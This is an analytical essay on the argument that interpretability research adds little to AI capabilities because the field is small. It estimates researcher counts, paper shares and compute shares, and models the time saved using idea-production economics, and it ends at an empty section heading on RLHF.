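# Relative field size as an argument that interpretability adds little to AI capabilities

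## The claim and the reasoning behind it

Interpretability research explains a trained AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Much of it is motivated by safety, because people who can see how a model reaches its answers have a better chance of catching deception and other faults that tests of its outputs miss. But understanding how a model works is also useful for building better ones, and by 2023 some AI safety researchers worried publicly that their findings could speed up the technology they hoped to make safe. One post from that debate, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, argues that there are reasons to keep even interpretability results from circulating widely.

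The field-size argument is a common reply to concerns about capability spillover, which is progress in AI capabilities caused by work done for another purpose. Capabilities research, the work meant to make AI systems more able or cheaper to train and run, has far more people and computing power than interpretability research. According to this argument, anything the much smaller field adds to capabilities by accident must therefore be negligible.

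### What the two fields do

Interpretability exists because nobody writes the algorithms that neural networks learn, and usually nobody knows what they are. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts a network's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it computes) until the outputs are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as people deciding how a model learns but not what it learns.

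A study by Neel Nanda and colleagues shows what filling that gap involves. They examined a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve, but the network turned each number into sine and cosine waves, combined the waves so that the angles added up, and chose the answer where the waves lined up best. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate how unfamiliar a model's methods can be, and points out that researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect.

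Day-to-day capabilities research looks quite different. One example is Muon, an optimizer that appeared in 2024. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training examples, and AdamW had been the usual choice for large language models. Muon treats a layer's weights as a grid and evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), a paper on a later variant, Liu and colleagues adapted Muon to large-scale training in 2025, and the developers of two large models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, then adopted their changes. In experiments at the time of that adaptation, Muon was roughly twice as computationally efficient as AdamW. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which means that better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Muon's update rule doesn't depend on knowing what algorithm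 a trained model has learned.

Understanding a model could help people improve it, partly because applications tend to follow basic science, as better medicine followed better biology. Someone who knows which parts of a network's computation don't affect the final answer can also skip them to run the model faster, and someone who can trace a behaviour to particular training examples can choose better examples. Sharkey and colleagues list both uses, and they expect that mechanistic understanding could lead to more efficient architectures and better training procedures. They include "improved network design" among the practical goals that define the field.

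The border between interpretability and capabilities research is disputed. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones people can use directly to improve models, and that a definition of the field that excludes the improvement step is too narrow. He also counts as interpretability the informal analysis of how networks behave, which many capabilities researchers do routinely. His definition gives the field more researchers and more contributions than a narrow one does. An estimate will mislead if it counts researchers under one definition and contributions under the other.

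### Three routes from understanding to capability

In April 2023, the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan published the fullest early treatment of the worry, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover the actual algorithms inside a network, as in the clock example. They asked whether findings in the field might raise capabilities faster than they help alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and described three ways the harm could come about.

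The most obvious way interpretability could add to capabilities is through a direct insight, where a researcher tries to make a network easier to understand and finds that the change also makes it more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where this had happened. Their closest example was work that had made networks somewhat more interpretable with almost no loss in performance.

An interpretability result can also motivate someone else's work. Two capabilities papers cited research on induction heads as a core motivation, and the papers' authors confirmed this. Induction heads are components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it.

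Finally, interpretability tools can speed up experiments. If an engineer can reliably detect from a model's internals whether it has learned an intended concept, they no longer have to infer this from long rounds of testing and can try more variations in the same time.

Because the argument compares head counts, it matters who does the work in each route. Interpretability researchers produce direct insights themselves. With motivation and tools, they supply a starting point or an instrument, and capabilities researchers do most of the work. The size of the capabilities field is then no longer a clear reason to expect little spillover, because a larger field also has more people who can use the results.

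Hobbhahn and Chan did not think interpretability had contributed much to capabilities so far. They wrote that most advances in capabilities had come from high-level insights and trial and error, with little detailed understanding of networks. But they suspected that interpretability's usefulness for capabilities rises in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. If so, its small contribution might only mean that the tools were still too weak to be useful for anything. They advised showing work with high capabilities potential to a small trusted circle first and publishing the rest widely.

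### Two statements of the argument

One of the clearest statements of the field-size argument is a comment under that post. The commenter objected that with "so few people working on interp" and so many on capabilities, publishing looks, at least naively, "so good for relative progress". Anyone who wants to hold results back would therefore need a strong argument that interpretability in particular is good for capabilities, and the commenter thought the evidence did not support that. A comment further down the thread supports this view on the grounds that getting more out of the training process is hard and many people are already trying, so researchers who are not trying will probably not manage it.

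Paul Christiano had made a more general version of the argument three months earlier, about safety research as a whole. Until the start of 2021 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings of its answers. Critics said this work had hastened dangerous capabilities by making AI products more useful and profitable. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) responds with some points specific to RLHF, then offers the rule of thumb that one should expect "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress". Christiano's reasons are that safety researchers are "a small fraction of people", that they are "very much not focused on accelerating things effectively", and that they work in a domain with "diminishing returns to simultaneous human effort". When thousands of people are already working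 on a problem, one more adds less than the average, because people duplicate each other's efforts and the easy ideas are found first.

Both statements are more qualified than the versions people repeat in conversation. The commenter used "naively" to mark the claim as a starting point. Christiano added that the details of a particular case can overturn his expectation, though he thought most people who raised the worry were not engaging with the details realistically. Both are claims about what to believe before looking at the evidence, and about who then needs to give an argument.

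### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The size ratio is small. There are few interpretability researchers for each capabilities researcher, and they use a small share of the compute.
2. Output per person is no higher than in capabilities work. The average interpretability researcher adds at most as much to capabilities as the average capabilities researcher does.
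3. Progress follows effort. A small addition to the total research effort brings at most a proportionally small addition to the pace of progress.
4. Therefore interpretability's capability spillover is negligible.

Let *s* be the size ratio and *w* the spillover weight, meaning the capability progress per interpretability researcher relative to that of one capabilities researcher. Interpretability then contributes as much to capabilities as increasing the capabilities workforce by a fraction *s* × *w*. With invented figures of 1/100 for *s* and 1/2 for *w*, that is a half-percent increase. Under premise 3, capabilities progress then speeds up by at most half a percent. The returns exponent λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to effort. Premise 3 holds if λ is 1 or less, and if λ is below 1, returns diminish and the gain is smaller still.

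Christiano's three reasons fit this scheme fairly well. The small fraction of people is premise 1, the lack of focus on acceleration supports premise 2, and diminishing returns support premise 3. The last support is weaker than it looks, because returns diminish when many people work on the same problem, and interpretability researchers may be searching where capabilities researchers have seldom looked. If so, easy ideas may remain there, and the crowding that lowers the value of one more capabilities researcher could raise *w*.

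The counterclaim is that a single key insight can be worth more than years of ordinary work by many researchers, so a small field that produces one may advance capabilities much further than its head count suggests. This is an objection to premise 2. On this view, interpretability researchers are few, but their average output need not be low, because the average includes the rare enormous result. Hobbhahn and Chan made the same point when they called impactful findings heavy-tailed, meaning that a small number of results account for most of the impact.

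*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, another post from the debate, describes how this might happen. An interpretability team publishes a result with implications for model performance, perhaps without noticing them. The wider field, which had treated interpretability as an academic curiosity, takes up the result and finds it far more productive than its old methods. The post distinguishes such new-paradigm discoveries from small improvements within an existing paradigm, such as better-tuned training settings. Its author doubts that most interpretability research helps much with the small improvements, because capabilities researchers already run those experiments too quickly for current interpretability tools to be useful. If that is right, a typical year of interpretability work is poor evidence about *w*, because years with no visible effect on capabilities could precede one with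 a large effect.

The spillover weight *w* may also change as interpretability improves. One researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan collected, listed only as Lucius, thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still very bad. He guessed that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expected that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. A value of *w* measured while the tools are weak is little help in estimating the spillover at that level.

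### Three meanings of "negligible"

People who agree that the spillover is negligible may still be agreeing to different things.

Some mean that a single project has a negligible effect. Experienced researchers usually mean this when they reassure newcomers. Hobbhahn and Chan thought it very unlikely that a first project, especially one without a mentor, could do much harm, and Nanda told newcomers that such a project would probably not produce good research, "let alone accidentally produce a real capabilities advance". This is reasonable advice for a worried student, but it does not apply to the whole field, because small effects add up. If a thousand projects each speed up capabilities by a thousandth of a percent, together they speed them up by about one percent.

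Others mean that the whole field is negligible, which is the conclusion of the numbered argument. This much stronger claim needs a standard for how small a contribution must be to count as negligible. Christiano's phrase was "a small part of total progress", but a small part of something very large can still matter. He later gave a rough estimate, above zero, of his own contribution through RLHF.

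A third group means that the spillover is negligible next to the safety benefit. The commenter's phrase "relative progress" fits this meaning. Suppose interpretability has accumulated 100 units of work and capabilities research 10,000. A paper worth one unit to each adds 1 percent to interpretability and 0.01 percent to capabilities, so publishing it improves the balance. Someone can accept this and still believe that the spillover is large. Nanda comes close to that position. If the field's ambitious hopes come true, he expects the results to be valuable for both safety and capabilities, and still far better on net than most capabilities work.

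This last meaning depends on how much interpretability does for safety, which does not appear in the numbered argument. In August 2025 Potts, an enthusiast for the field, wrote that it had not yet come close to making AI safer and that he had no success story to point to. A year later *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) noted that some developers of frontier models had begun to use interpretability to supplement their evaluations of alignment. Comparing the number of people in the two fields cannot show how much this use contributes to safety.

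## How large the two fields are

The field-size argument assumes that interpretability is tiny compared with capabilities research. Estimating the size ratio *s* requires counting the researchers in both fields, and the result depends heavily on who belongs in each. Interpretability is easier to count because it is young and many of its researchers work in organisations that describe their work as AI safety.

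### Interpretability researchers

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that technical AI safety research had about 600 full-time equivalents (two people working half time count as one), up from his estimate of 300 in 2022.

McAleese built the figure from a list of 70 organisations that did technical safety research, 67 of them still active. He estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, and described the final numbers as intuitive guesses. He also gave every organisation a category, and the ten under "interpretability" have 122 staff between them, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic accounts for 40 of them and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, for 29.

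McAleese gave each organisation only one category, so 122 is a rough figure that overcounts interpretability researchers in some places and undercounts them in others. He put everyone he counted at Anthropic under interpretability, although the company does other safety research. He put all 30 people he counted at Google DeepMind under miscellaneous safety research, although he named its mechanistic interpretability team as an example of the teams he meant to include.

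McAleese probably missed more people than he wrongly included. Several readers thought his numbers for the large laboratories were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese agreed that he might be underestimating them, and said these companies could have many employees who work on safety part of the time. His count is also incomplete for universities. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10, and said that many academics work on safety without calling it that. Chinese research groups are also largely missing.

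Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between his 2022 and 2025 posts. The reader argued that if the estimates rise similarly again, the true number today is 50 to 100 percent higher than the published one. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change in how he filled in earlier years. Doubling his interpretability figure gives 244, a reasonable upper estimate of the number of full-time specialists in 2025.

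### Papers

Conference papers give a second measure, which covers the academics McAleese missed. In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify every paper that the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields.

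| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Interpretability was the largest safety subfield, with 657 papers over the whole period, or 28 percent of the safety papers and 1.2 percent of all 55,794 papers. Its share of all papers must be higher now, because most safety papers date from the last three years. If interpretability still made up 28 percent of safety papers in 2026, it had about 280 papers that year, or 2.4 percent of all the papers the conferences accepted.

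These numbers use a narrow definition. The model had a separate class for explainability, so the 657 papers exclude some that Potts would call interpretability, and the team behind the classification described the boundary as fuzzy. Such counts can change greatly with the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *ai safety*, a page of publication statistics, lists 11,829 English-language safety articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the world total. That implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide, while the conference classification has 585 safety papers for the same years. Some of this hundredfold gap comes from the much larger pool of journals and conferences, and some from a broader definition of safety research.

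The conference data also show that an organisation-based head count can miss many researchers. The team found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve. Even if the search overlooked some links, most of the authors work outside the organisations that a count like McAleese's covers.

If a paper has five authors on average and each author appears on two papers a year, the 12,249 papers of 2025 would have had about 30,000 authors, and the roughly 210 interpretability papers among them about 500. Many of those 500 will be students who write one interpretability paper and then move on, so the figure is compatible with 122 or 244 full-time specialists.

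It is less clear whether *s* is rising or falling. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21 percent a year to his head count for technical safety, and one reader compared this with data suggesting 30 to 40 percent for capabilities research. On those figures *s* is falling, if interpretability grows as fast as the rest of technical safety. But McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early counts and makes growth look slower than it was. The rising safety share in the table is better evidence about the trend, at least for published research.

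### Which capabilities researchers to count

The denominator is harder, because people disagree about who actually moves AI capabilities forward.

The broadest definition of the capabilities field includes everyone who publishes in machine learning, because a laboratory can use any published method. However, most conference papers never affect how anyone trains a leading model, so this definition counts many people who contribute almost nothing to the progress that worries safety researchers.

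A narrower count of the capabilities field includes only research staff at the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. These researchers have enough compute to test whether an idea still works at large scale, which few academics can do. Even this group includes people who mostly build evaluations or adapt models for products, and some who work on safety.

The narrowest comparison group is the people who design architectures and training methods, such as the optimizer Muon. If interpretability ever yields a key insight for capabilities, it will probably concern architectures or training methods too, so these researchers are the natural comparison for anyone worried about such insights.

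The table shows how each choice changes *s*. The number of machine-learning authors comes from the calculation above. The other two group sizes are assumed round numbers, and a careful count could easily halve or double either of them.

| Capabilities researchers | Size of group | *s* with 122 interpretability researchers | *s* with 244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All machine-learning authors | 30,000 (estimate) | 0.4% | 0.8% |
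| Research staff at frontier laboratories | 5,000 (assumption) | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Designers of architectures and training methods | 1,000 (assumption) | 12% | 24% |

The top row compares full-time interpretability specialists with anyone who published a paper in the other field, which understates interpretability's relative size. Counting published authors in both fields gives 500 against 30,000, or 1.7 percent. The bottom row compares the whole interpretability field, including its engineers and students, with a select part of the other field, even though only some interpretability researchers do work that could lead to a better architecture.

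### Compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, gives figures on how the company divides its computing power. Safety research received about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic spent on AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic called the estimate conservative and warned that the share is a poor guide to total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

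Interpretability accounts for only part of that 6 percent, and the reported figure does not separate it from other safety research. If its share of safety compute matched its 28 percent share of safety papers, interpretability would use about 1.7 percent of Anthropic's research compute. The true figure could well be lower, because researchers who test new alignment training have to train a model, while interpretability researchers can study a finished one.

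The way companies classify their compute is also a problem. Anthropic did not count work that advances both capabilities and safety as safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited accounts of their compute use, and they would classify any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. This rule suits their goal of slowing AI development by limiting capabilities compute, but it is a bad way to measure *s*. An interpretability project that clearly helped someone build a better model would count as capabilities, and the compute still classified as safety would be the compute with the least spillover.

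When the ratios for people and compute differ, a model of how the two combine can help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one that Ryan Greenblatt devised:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Researchers supply ideas and the code to test them, and compute runs the tests, so each is of limited use without the other. Suppose that both fields produce results this way, and that interpretability has 12 percent as many researchers as the architecture and training group but only 1.7 percent as much compute. Its output would then be about 5 percent of that group's, less than half of what we would expect from head count alone. This estimate is too low if interpretability can make discoveries with small experiments, as it did in the clock example.

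Recent evidence bears on how much compute and ideas each matter. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. The total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*.

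If Kaplan is right that better methods drive most of the progress, the field-size argument should count the people who invent methods, which favours the narrow denominators. An outside insight into methods would also matter more than if progress came mainly from building bigger data centres. But Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Inventing a method takes many experiments, and the capabilities side can run far more of them.

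### AI researchers in both fields

Head counts made sense as a measure of effort when people did nearly all the work, which is no longer the case at the leading laboratories. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it could do most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, and it did none of the work entirely on its own.

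According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 task types. Claude investigated how people carried out each type, and a separate instance of Claude rated how automated it was. The 26 percent figure therefore depends on an AI model's judgement of AI work. It is also a share of tasks, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the research went.

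The evaluation organisation METR attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined internal evidence, most of which Anthropic then redacted from the published version. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more research compute to keep its faster researchers supplied with experiments, and that AI's own share falls below half after accounting for that compute. On either account, a laboratory's effort can grow substantially even if its number of employees stays the same.

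AI changes *s* only if it increases output by different proportions in the two fields. If it doubles every researcher's output, the ratio does not change. If it triples output in capabilities research and doubles it in interpretability, a ratio of 2.4 percent falls to 1.6 percent.

Capabilities research may gain more from AI agents than interpretability does. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) notes that agents can already try ideas and refine them without human help in well-defined settings. Much capabilities work is well defined in this way, because an agent can change a training method, measure the model's performance and keep whatever improves it. An interpretability project produces an explanation, which someone has to judge for correctness. Capabilities teams also have more compute on which to run agents.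 As agents take over more of the labour, the ratio of labour between the two fields should move towards the ratio of their compute.

Anthropic's compute figures might show how the balance between the two fields is changing, but two news reports disagree on what they mean. IT之家 reports that safety research received about 12 percent of the compute used in research that AI itself carried out, twice its share of research compute overall. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the 12 percent is the portion of all research compute that went to AI-driven work, which would not tell us safety's share of that work. Even if IT之家 is right, the figure doesn't prove that AI agents are shifting research towards safety. Large training runs account for much of the capabilities compute in the overall total, so safety's share could be higher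 in AI-driven research simply because that category includes fewer of them.

Interpretability has gained something from AI labour, but less than paper counts suggest. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, and the share with a single author rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2026. Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the programme, ran all the submissions through a detector of AI-written text. Papers by lone authors, and by people who were first author on several submissions, looked more AI-generated than average, and heavily AI-generated papers were much less likely to be accepted. The detector flagged little text in more than 90 percent of the papers chosen as spotlights. It measures only writing style, so some of the spotlight authors may have used AI for their experiments. Still, the fivefold rise in submissions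 over two years overstates the growth in good research.

Other conferences are also growing roughly exponentially, so the same inflation affects both sides of the ratio. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and recommends tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time. Until laboratories publish such data by field, outsiders cannot tell whether AI labour is raising or lowering *s*.

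### The range for the size ratio

Measured by people, *s* ranges from about 0.4 to 24 percent. The choice of denominator accounts for a factor of 30 in this sixtyfold range, and the uncertainty about McAleese's count accounts for a factor of two. Measured by papers, *s* is 1.2 percent over the whole period since 2019 and perhaps 2.4 percent in 2026. Measured by compute, Anthropic's 6 percent for all safety research suggests something like 1 or 2 percent for interpretability, but that figure covers only one week at one company. A fair estimate is a few percent relative to frontier laboratories as a whole, and above 10 percent relative to the people who design architectures and training methods, if there are about a thousand of them.

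Choosing a broader denominator lowers the ratio *s* but doesn't make the spillover smaller. The spillover weight *w* compares an interpretability researcher with the *average* capabilities researcher, and that average falls as the group takes in more people who contribute little. Suppose that 1,000 designers produce practically all capabilities progress, and that an interpretability researcher contributes a tenth as much as one of them. Then *s* is 12 percent, *w* is 0.1, and interpretability adds about 1.2 percent to the total. If the same progress is averaged over all 30,000 machine-learning authors, *s* drops to 0.4 percent, but *w* rises to 3 because the average author contributes only a thirtieth as much as a designer. The product is still 1.2 percent.

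The second premise of the field-size argument, that *w* is at most 1, is much easier to defend with a narrow denominator than with a broad one. Anyone who cites the 0.4 percent ratio has to show that interpretability researchers add no more to capabilities than the average author of a machine-learning paper, and most of those authors add very little.

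## From a share of researchers to time gained

The product *s* × *w* gives interpretability's contribution to capabilities as a share of the workforce, but people who worry about spillover want to know how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of it. The conversion takes only a few lines of arithmetic and shows which unknowns matter, but people who use the field-size argument seldom write it out.

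### The formula

Let *N* be the number of capabilities researchers and *n* the number of interpretability researchers, so that *s* = *n*/*N*. If each interpretability researcher counts as *w* capabilities researchers, the total research effort is *N* + *w* × *n*, and

pace of progress ∝ (*N* + *w* × *n*)^λ

The returns exponent λ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace rises when effort rises by 1 percent. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

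Without interpretability the pace would be proportional to *N*^λ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives (1 + *w* × *s*)^λ, which is close to 1 + λ × *w* × *s* when *w* × *s* is small. If capabilities researchers working alone would need a time *T* to reach some level of AI, interpretability therefore brings that level forward by

time gained ≈ λ × *w* × *s* × *T*

Suppose there are 100 interpretability researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, with five years to go. These round, illustrative numbers make *s* 1 percent, which is lower than the few percent found by comparing with the frontier laboratories. The table shows the days gained for several values of *w* and λ.

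| Spillover weight *w* | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 10 | 34 | 85 | 126 | 166 |

With λ at 0.5, interpretability advances capabilities by less than a day if its researchers are a tenth as productive for capabilities as full-time capabilities researchers, and by almost three months if they are ten times as productive. No other part of the formula affects the result this much. Moving λ from 0.2 to 1 changes the result about fivefold. McAleese's count of interpretability researchers might be too low by a factor of two, but correcting that would at most double the gain. The larger disagreements, about who counts as a capabilities researcher, cancel out in the product *s* × *w*. So knowing only that interpretability is 1 percent of the size of capabilities research isn't enough to determine whether the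 gain is a day or three months.

A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected to head counts, arguing that progress on capabilities is much easier than on alignment. Christiano replied that this raises the numerator and the denominator together. If capability gains are easy to find, they are also easy to find for the thousands of people who look for them full time. An argument for changing *w* has to rest on a difference between the two groups, such as what they know or where they are looking.

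The formula also assumes that both fields stay the same size for five years, but they have been growing fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that staff numbers at frontier laboratories grow roughly 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, most of the work happens near the end of the five years, when a day of research accomplishes far more than it does now, so the same contribution saves fewer days. If both fields keep growing that quickly, the saving of nine days in the middle of the table falls to about four. If progress instead accelerates because AI systems help build their successors, while staff and chips stay fixed, the saving remains nine days, provided that interpretability keeps adding half a percent to the pace throughout.

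### Values of the returns exponent

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of technology = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

where *A* is the level of technology, *I* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort adds at any given moment.

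Only λ appears in the formula for time gained. A high β makes the remaining time *T* longer but leaves the fraction saved unchanged. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) calculates that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s. This is mainly evidence about β, because the chip designers of 1971 had already used up many of the easy ideas. A low λ would mean that researchers working in the *same* year get in each other's way. People sometimes confuse the two and cite the finding as proof that one more researcher hardly matters.

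Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for their main results. They noted that economists don't agree on its value, and they checked their findings with λ at 3/4. They expected λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run. A country that tried to double its research within a year would have to hire less talented people and would duplicate a lot of work, while gradual growth causes less of both. Interpretability has grown over several years, so a long-run value seems more appropriate.

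Other estimates are lower. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled many earlier studies and found an average λ of around 0.2 and some evidence of publication bias. Studies that measured research effort by labour tended to find higher values. The field-size argument is based on the number of people in each field, so 0.2 is probably too low for it.

Better statistics may not settle the question. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to American data for 1948 to 2014. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of more than 0.8, so they could not rule out zero. Research effort and productivity had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data gave about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would.

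Data on AI have the same flaw. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This implies that λ divided by β is about 1, which is true whether both are 0.5 or both are 1.

So 0.5 is a guess from the middle of a wide range. Still, the range limits how much diminishing returns can strengthen the field-size argument. Christiano gave them as a reason to expect little spillover, but one more researcher among thousands adds little mainly because *N* is so large, and the size ratio already includes that. Diminishing returns then divide the result by two if λ is 0.5 and by five if it is 0.2. That reduction matters, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about *w*.

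### Crowded and uncrowded research

The expression *N* + *w* × *n* treats researchers as interchangeable after adjusting for productivity. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for AI research because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks that can't fully replace each other, so a shortage in one task holds back the rest.

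Pooling also assumes that interpretability researchers join the same crowded search as everyone else. If they search different ground instead, a simple formula is

pace of progress ∝ *N*^λ + *q* × *n*^λ

where *q* is how much capability progress the second line of research would yield, relative to the first, if equally many people worked on each. With λ at 0.5, the 10,000 capabilities researchers contribute 100 units and the 100 interpretability researchers contribute 10 × *q*. If *q* is 1, capabilities progress is 10 percent faster, and over five years the gain is 166 days instead of nine. The pooled formula would need a *w* of 21 to give the same answer.

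Diminishing returns now favour the small field, because its few members still have easy ideas to work on. Lowering λ to 0.2 strengthens this effect, so that with *q* at 1, interpretability would add 40 percent to the pace.

A *q* of 1 is far too high for people who are not trying to improve capabilities, but with λ at 0.5, a *q* of only 0.05 produces the original nine days. Anyone who dismisses the spillover because of diminishing returns is therefore assuming either that interpretability researchers explore the same ideas as capabilities researchers, or that the different ideas they explore are of very little use for capabilities.

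New lines of research have not, on average, made up for the exhaustion of old ones, which is some historical evidence against a high *q*. Bloom and colleagues considered whether growth continues because new lines supply enough fresh ideas to hold research productivity steady across the economy, even as it falls within every product. But since the 1930s, American research effort has risen 23-fold and economy-wide research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. This average is weak evidence about any particular field, though, and it includes a few new lines, such as semiconductors, that turned out to be enormously productive.

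The two-line formula also overstates how separate the fields are. Most interpretability findings would help capabilities only after capabilities researchers had developed them, and those researchers would have to stop working on something else. The true figure probably lies between the results of the two formulas, which differ widely for a small field.

### If compute is the bottleneck

So far people have been the scarce input, but experiments also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 percent of its research and development compute on experiments in 2024 and 10 percent on final training runs.

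A rule from economics gives a rough correction. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the elasticity of research with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With no extra compute, 1 percent more researchers would then produce about a third of a percent more research, and the nine days in the example would shrink to three.

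This works for small changes near the present mix of people and compute. For larger changes, the result depends on how easily one can stand in for the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory short of compute can make up for it with more careful thought. Below 1, they are complements, and at 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

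Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model treated all research compute alike and gave 2.58, which makes people and compute good substitutes. Their second model accounted for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as models grow, and gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that people and compute cannot substitute for each other.

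We can't tell from the data which of them is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute because they had a figure for only one company in one year. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated the elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour in American research generally at 0.7 to 0.8 in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, so it is at least reasonable to guess that compute and researchers are moderate complements.

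If people and compute are strict complements and compute is scarce, additional ideas from interpretability researchers must wait for compute before they can be tested, so they have close to zero effect on the pace of capabilities progress. In that case, the field-size argument's conclusion is correct for ideas, whatever the number of researchers in each field.

Counting researchers gives the wrong answer for tools that reduce the need for compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of useful experiments depends partly on how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs to large ones. If they can learn enough from runs a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. Suppose an interpretability tool lets engineers see early in a small run whether a change will work at full scale, and this makes their compute go 1 percent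 further. With λ at 0.5 and compute as the only constraint, progress speeds up by half a percent, or nine days over five years. The gain is the same whether two people built the tool or a hundred. Hobbhahn and Chan's third route, in which interpretability speeds up experiments, therefore matters most when compute is scarce, and counting researchers is least informative for this route.

### The dispute over RLHF

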